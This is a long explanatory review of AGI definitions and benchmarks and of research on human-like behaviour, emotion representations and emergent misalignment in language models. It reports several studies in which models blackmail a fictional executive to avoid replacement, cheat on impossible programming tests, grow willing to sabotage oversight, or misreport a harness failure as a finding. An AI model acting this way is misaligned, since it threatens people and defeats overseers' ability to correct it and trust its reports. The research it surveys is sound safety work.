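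Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supply a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but two testers could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally. Speed counts as much as reasoning, so faster chips could raise a system's score without making it any better at solving problems.

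The definition leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so a high score would not mean that a system could replace most workers. It counts working out what other people think as part of reasoning, but no test measures what the system itself tends to pursue.

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published scores for its successors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 figures. A new score for memory storage would depend partly on whether testers let an assistant save notes to a file. With those notes, it might pass many of the tests without any change to its parameters, much as a person with amnesia can use a diary to keep appointments.

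### What an average leaves out

Suppose one system scores 50% in all ten abilities, and another scores 100% in five and 0% in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50%. But the first can make some progress on almost any task, while the second fails at every task that needs one of its missing abilities.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The even system still gets 50%, but the uneven one gets 0%.

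Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that strength in one area should not fully make up for failure in another. The arithmetic mean is too lenient for this purpose, while stricter averages can collapse to almost zero even when a system has improved a lot. Fourati therefore uses a whole family of averages:

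M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. With p = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The uneven system's roots are 10 and 0, which average 5, so its score is 25%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is even stricter. Fourati's final measure is the average score as p runs from −1 to 1.

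| Kind of average | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic) | 50% | 50% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| p = 0 (geometric) | 50% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic) | 50% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 50% | about 12% |

This measure puts GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24% when applied to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. It rewards developers for fixing a model's worst weakness. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, to 60%, but its geometric mean would reach about 54%.

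Some of the intermediate figures depend heavily on how the calculation treats zeros. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although one of its scores is zero, which makes the strict result 0%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula usable. If that number were 1%, the mean would be about 39%.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than its arithmetic mean is. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on that benchmark. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because it covers two models and uses a different benchmark for each. An easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean better.

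The measure makes sense for a job that needs every ability, but it can fail as a definition of intelligence. A deaf professor might score zero for auditory processing, and the strict geometric mean would then give her zero overall, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Before using it that way, researchers would have to establish which abilities are essential, because a formula cannot determine that.

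### Epoch's index and its own office work

Another way to grade a broad system is to combine many existing benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI does with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee broke the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). A programmer choosing between them by overall score alone would have picked the model that did worse on programming tests.

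Epoch also tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders held the models to Epoch's standards for its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each.

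A score of 65% still meant a failed task, because someone would have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

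In November Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

These tasks come from one organization, so the models might do better in a law firm. But a model can evidently lead the index without being ready to replace an employee. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Such benchmarks could easily miss weaknesses in judgement.

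The choice of tasks can also change which model comes first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. The researchers chose fields where they expected the most advanced models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their test, even though it was bad at software engineering.

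Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim that a system is generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, and the time and computing power allowed. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and succeeds on 95.5%. If one task in a hundred changes from something it can do to something it can't, its success rate falls to 94.5% and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI.

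Any pass mark has this problem, including the one in a driving test. Breadth is still worth measuring, but the problem is a good reason to publish a system's results on each task along with the total.

### Are humans general?

Most of these scales use human abilities as the standard for generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that humans are not general. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had earlier argued that AI would not develop a wish to dominate.

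They argue that evolution specialized people for surviving in the physical world, and that people overlook their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, but a program that plays far better is not especially hard to write. People call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which humans cannot do well.

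Goldfeder and colleagues add that resources are limited, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks can usually do them better. Gato's results fit this, since a network of the same size did much better at Atari games when trained only on those. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't. Like Chollet, they would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks.

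Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

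They are right about that fraction, but it matters less than it seems because most possible problems are arbitrary pairings of questions and answers that nobody would need to learn. "General" can also be relative. A general practitioner cannot treat every disease, but she treats a wider range than an eye surgeon does. The Carlsen example concerns level of performance, not breadth. Stockfish plays better chess than Carlsen, but Carlsen can also hold a conversation and find his way around a city.

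Their objection is stronger against using human abilities as a complete list. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any scientist, but this would earn it no points on the ten-ability test. A scale built only from human abilities will miss whatever AI can do that people can't. But their own proposal needs a list too, because someone has to decide which tasks are "important".

### The "AGI era" dispute of September 2026

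When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer and pointed to its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

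Whether Brockman's and Huang's claims about AGI are correct depends on the definition, but neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

| Definition of AGI | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad ability, including learning new tasks from a prompt | Yes, as did the leading models of 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level: at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Unsettled, because nobody has agreed on the tasks |
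| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten human abilities | Not established, because nobody seems to have published a score |
| ARC Prize: able to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | Strong evidence from games, little from skills that take years |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not on the evidence so far |

OpenAI's definition is one of the hardest to meet. Morris and colleagues match it to their Virtuoso level, three levels above the one that fits Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of work from many parts of the economy. These results are impressive for one system, but they fall far short of what the definition requires, which is outperforming people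 at most paid work. Epoch's trial also counts against the claim that the definition has been met, though only for one kind of employer.

Whether Astra reaches the Competent level is less clear. It failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own staff, but those staff may be considerably better at their jobs than the median skilled adult. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure that testers would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure could rule out full marks on the ten-ability test but not the Competent level, because Morris and colleagues allow a general system some failures.

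Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks no definition is stable enough to support Brockman's claim. She also objects to the charter's emphasis on economic value, because wages and regulation partly determine which work is valuable, and care or ethical judgement may be given little value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

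Aguilera Briones had compared definitions in the same way a few months earlier in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only where the definition counted performance on tasks. It failed under the ten-ability definition, the DeepMind levels and Chollet's learning-based approach, and was undecided under economic definitions. He did all the scoring himself, so another judge might disagree in places.

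One of those results already looks dated. Aguilera Briones rejected the claim under Chollet's approach because the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%, but Astra has since learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. New evidence can change the verdict under a fixed definition, but it can't show which definition to use, because people want the term for different purposes. An employer may care most about reliable work, while a scientist may care most about how a system learns.

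The claims also named a particular model, so only that model's abilities should count. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. Producing the proof is therefore evidence about the internal model rather than Astra.

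## Human-like behaviour in models trained on human text, 2022–2026

The broadest AI systems so far are language models, and they often behave like people. They express frustration when a task goes badly, prefer some tasks to others, and in some tests have blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them. Their training on an enormous amount of human writing could explain the likeness whether or not breadth has anything to do with it, so they are not clear evidence that broad ability brings human motives. Bostrom expected digital copies of brains to inherit human motives, and Drexler allows that language models can learn survival-oriented behaviour from text.

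### The persona selection model

In February 2026 Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, the theory that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a network learned to simulate in pre-training. Those characters include real people, fictional people, and AI systems from novels and news stories. If the theory is right, an AI assistant's behaviour depends largely on the traits of the selected character, called the Assistant.

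The idea predates its name. In 2022 Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus each described language models as simulating the agents behind a text, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating chatbots as role-players. Marks and colleagues credit them and several later writers, and do not claim the idea is original.

To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In a simplified version of the theory, the network gives weight to several hypotheses about the Assistant and shifts the weight as evidence comes in, much as AIXI does with its hypotheses about the world. Suppose developers train a model on answers that contain a security hole nobody asked for. With invented numbers, the weights might change like this:

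| Character | Weight at the start | Chance of writing such an answer | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 98% | 1% | 58% | 3% |
| Careless | 1% | 20% | 12% | 13% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 30% | 83% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, so the examples would not change the weights. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too simple, because post-training also seems to teach networks some new things.

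The theory can explain several odd results. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never trained it on examples of doing so. The model had learned a fact about a character and applied it when playing that character.

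### Emotional language, human self-descriptions and shared features

Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful material, and joy after fixing a difficult bug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such language. Training for good performance is also unlikely to produce panic that harms performance, but a network that models the Assistant on people could easily produce it, because people in trouble often panic.

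Some models also describe themselves as human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These statements are good evidence for the theory because they are false and don't help the user, and details like the blazer most likely came from descriptions of people.

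Models sometimes draw on characters that are not human. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI risk, so the model was probably completing a familiar story about AI. Such a completion is therefore weak evidence of what a model would pursue.

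A model might repeat emotional phrases without using anything like a concept of emotion, so its text alone cannot establish how closely it resembles humans internally. Researchers have therefore used sparse autoencoders to break networks' internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic or trait. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when a model reads about people with those traits. When researchers activate the same features artificially, the Assistant shows those traits too. Lu and colleagues found a direction in networks' internal activity that tracks how much a character resembles the Assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals, and the direction already exists before post-training.

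Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased. Features that a network learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than those it learned later, so researchers may be finding mostly the human-like ones.

Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely make. A model with advanced mathematical ability may output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once contradicted itself twice in one answer about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who does not know the boiling point of water cannot write a character who does. Similarly, these mistakes may be failures in the network's portrayal of a competent person. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can count human-like behaviour as support and dismiss strange behaviour as a failed portrayal.

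### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence on emotion comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for internal representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write roughly 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged them over each emotion's stories. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, along with patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This left a distinct pattern, or vector, for each emotion.

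These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the messages differed by a single digit.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added small multiples of them to the network's activations, a technique called steering. In one scenario, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognized the test too often to attempt blackmail.

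| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

With the "calm" vector reduced, the model described its choice in one transcript as "BLACKMAIL OR DEATH". Reducing the "nervous" vector also raised the blackmail rate, but in those runs the model's reasoning was confident rather than panicked and showed few moral reservations. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced blackmail, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

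The researchers also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. One task required it to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. When steered towards "desperate", it wrote a program that checked ten numbers, assumed the rest followed the same pattern, and used a shortcut formula. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

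The vectors also predicted behaviour without artificial steering. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. This suggests that the model partly imitates how people act under pressure. A planner that valued survival only as a means would work out whether blackmail served its goal, and would have no obvious use for a representation of desperation. But the experiment did not test whether Claude would still resist replacement after finishing its task, so it cannot rule out that survival also served some other goal.

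Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. The vectors' activity was also largely similar before and after post-training. Both results fit the persona selection model, because they suggest the network learned about emotions by predicting characters in general and later applied that knowledge to the Assistant.

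Post-training made emotion vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in the Assistant, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. When a user asked about Anthropic possibly retiring the model, the version without post-training denied having a strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained version answered that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The first version's denial may be an imitation, since pre-training data includes many examples of older chatbots denying that they have feelings.

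Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, meaning that internal representations of an emotion make the model behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. Their study does not address whether Claude feels anything. Unlike a person, a language model has no heartbeat or hormones. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and found no convincing evidence of one, though the network can use earlier text to activate the same emotion again. The blackmail results are evidence about the model's motives but not about its experience, because they would be the same whether or not it felt anything.

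### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a broader set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

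The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues trained on the same kind of code but had the user ask for it for a security course, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on secure code did not cause the effect either. Under the persona selection model, someone who secretly puts a security hole in a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who supplies it for a lesson is only being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

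Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found similar effects outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed the effect.

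Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Activating it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better. The bad training had apparently strengthened the network's existing representation of a kind of character.

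Nadaf tested this idea on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. He had the model process identical answers with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. When he removed this "reckless" pattern throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

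The persona explanation fits the results well, but it might have fitted the opposite results too. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. Suppose the network started with twenty times as much weight on "careless" as on "malicious", and both characters wrote insecure code equally often. The ratio would stay at twenty to one after any number of examples of insecure code, and the theory would predict a sloppy but harmless Assistant. The theory would be more convincing if its defenders used it to predict results in advance.

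### A rival explanation based on similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and does not require an evil persona. Before training the model on harmful examples, they used its activations to measure how similar each test question was to those examples. After the training, another AI system rated how harmful the model's answers were. Answers tended to be less harmful when the question was less similar to the training data. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

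The researchers compared the trained models with models they had instructed to be evil. The instructed models were more harmful on average, but their harmfulness had no consistent relation to similarity. If bad training had made the Assistant evil in every situation, the trained models should have behaved more like the instructed ones.

Misalignment also depended on the format of the training data. It fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content, or made similar changes to other datasets. A simple version of the persona theory does not predict such a large drop, because a person who gives harmful medical advice is presumably just as malicious when writing it in code.

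This is good evidence against a wholesale change of character, but weaker evidence against a change that depends on context, since a person can be cruel at work and kind at home. Similarity alone also doesn't easily explain why asking for the insecure code makes so much difference when the code is nearly the same. But that result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on the two versions, the original pattern reversed, with misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time for the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

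Another explanation is that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so a loss of safety training cannot be the whole cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training damages a network's ability to keep characters apart, rather than only giving more weight to a bad one.

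Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of the misaligned characters. They identified features that caused misalignment in four openly available models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, domination and the pursuit of power. Models trained on those documents did not reliably become misaligned, but models did when trained on the same content after an AI system had rewritten it as questions and answers. One plausible reason is that answers in the Assistant's own voice give a network information about the Assistant rather than about villains in a story. The AI system's phrasing may also have contributed, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

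The effect can be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. After they evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Researchers have to rule out such differences before inferring a lasting change of character from these experiments.

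Both explanations are probably partly right. The persona features can clearly change behaviour, and similarity to the training data helps predict where the change will appear. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will account for everything the language model does.

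### Does the network have aims of its own?

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that plays it might have goals too. Some people picture the network as a shoggoth (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories) wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for its own alien reasons and might one day stop. The opposite view compares the network to an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth, and also discuss several in between.

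| View | Where the aims are | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | In the network, which may have alien goals | No |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | Not entirely |
| Actor | In another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Operating system | In the Assistant | Yes |

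On the router view, a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even if no character cares about keeping the user's attention. Similarly, a network might be able to play both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then be deceptive even though Bob answers honestly.

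One experiment counts against the simplest form of the operating-system view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem or ask it for help poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while the network without post-training usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

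A neutral simulator should not let the Assistant's preferences affect a coin that someone else tosses. Supporters of the shoggoth view could explain this effect by saying that the network itself now has those preferences, while supporters of the operating-system view could say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, though the preference it found was the Assistant's and not an alien one.

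Other evidence makes a strong shoggoth view less likely. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly behave like ordinary text predictors, whereas a hidden agent with stable goals might be expected to act on them there too. For example, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. However, post-trained models still refuse to continue some extremely harmful texts.

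Marks and colleagues also argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has. Pre-training has taught it to simulate many agents with different goals, so adapting one of them is probably easier than building a new one. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. The argument is plausible for training that rewards helpful conversation, but less so for training that rewards something no character in human writing has done. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

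### Training on task success

Developers now also train language models with rewards for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. AlphaZero learned to pursue victory from self-play alone, so that goal could not have come from a human character. A language model starts from human text, but enough training with rewards might make it less like a person.

There is still little direct evidence for such a change. In one study of how post-training alters a network, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern matters like refusing requests. Donoway and colleagues found that small language models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities rather than only drawing out existing ones. Both results suggest that later training can add something that did not come from simulating people, but neither shows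 that it produces less human motives.

Some models' reasoning has moved away from ordinary prose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used a compact notation for the ARC-AGI-3 games, although a person solving the same puzzles might well use shorthand too. Researchers worry that rewards could eventually produce "neuralese", a notation that works well for the model but that people cannot read. Marks and colleagues do not know whether the persona selection model rules this out. The reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but the network might treat it only as a calculation.

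Rewards can also push a model towards another human-like character. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its reasoning began to mention a "bad boy" persona and characters such as "AntiGPT". By contrast, a model they rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. It looks more like a system that has learned to get past obstacles than like a villain from fiction.

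MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat during realistic training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that this misalignment disappeared when the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. The broader misbehaviour therefore depended on what the model had learned about the sort of character who cheats, as well as on the reward for cheating.

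*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on a discussion site, argues that models' likeness to people will not last. Human writing contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so a network trained far beyond human ability would have to extrapolate what the Assistant would become. Repeated rewards for mathematics and programming are also very different from the way people grow up, so the essay predicts that they will produce different values. One reader replied that the motives already present would probably persist, since a model would not suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. Nobody has tested either prediction at that level of ability.

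Human-like patterns have so far persisted through much of this training. Sofroniew and colleagues examined records of Claude's reinforcement learning and found the "panicked" vector active when a program Claude was operating stopped responding. Marks and colleagues write that the persona selection model did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition, not a measurement. They think it could fail if developers train AI to work with unfamiliar data from industrial sensors, or to run hundreds of factories at once, because human characters provide little pattern for such work.

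### Human text or breadth?

The effects of human text and broad ability are hard to separate, because every broad system so far has learned from human writing, and systems that learned without it, such as AlphaZero, are narrow.

Several comparisons suggest that models' human-like behaviour comes from human text rather than from broad ability. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's apparent character with 6,000 examples, without having to broaden its abilities. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion parameters, as Vetter and colleagues note, and those models are far less capable than GPT-4o. Tice and colleagues varied the proportion of pre-training text about AI systems behaving well or badly, and the resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. The details of the behaviour also point to human text. Claiming to wear a blazer or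 to have human ancestors does not help a system solve general problems, and Claude's emotion vectors were present before post-training made it an assistant.

Language models' human-like behaviour seems to come from their training data rather than from the breadth of their abilities. They are not an exception to the claim that ability does not bring human motives, because they acquired both their abilities and this behaviour from human text. The behaviour still matters, because a model that imitates desperation can blackmail someone, and the human writing it learns from describes cruelty as well as kindness.

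The strongest evidence against this conclusion would be a broad system that learned only from simulated worlds and rewards, with no human text or demonstrations, and still developed something like vengefulness or a fear of death. Resistance to shutdown would count only if it persisted when it no longer served any other goal. Other evidence against the conclusion would be a language model that behaved just as emotionally when trained without most emotional and personal writing, or models trained on the same data whose motives became more human whenever their abilities became broader.

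## Measuring what models pursue separately from what they can do, 2025–2026

A system can score low on a test of ability because it lacked the skill or because it did not use it, and a high score doesn't show what the system would have done if it hadn't been instructed to do the task. Similarly, a driving examiner can find out whether a candidate can keep to the speed limit, but not whether she will when she is late for work.

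Researchers use "propensity" for what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Propensity is hard to measure because a model that never breaks into other people's computers may be well behaved or just bad at breaking in. Studies of propensity therefore have to estimate ability separately or hold it fixed.

### Towers of blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took the first approach. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

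goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-use score − random score)

The full-use score is what the model would get if it used all of its relevant skill. A result of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

To estimate the full-use score, the researchers split a task into parts and tested each part alone. In the simplest task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. One measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 25 is typically off by about 0.2 cm. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding similar errors to the true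 heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.4 cm in the simulation, but its real towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (17.4 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16.2 cm in the simulation would score 1 for building the same towers.

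Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the difference may be noise. Every model measured a block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

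The models ranked in roughly the same order on harder tasks, such as dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Goal-directedness therefore seems fairly stable, and it differs from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its skills allowed.

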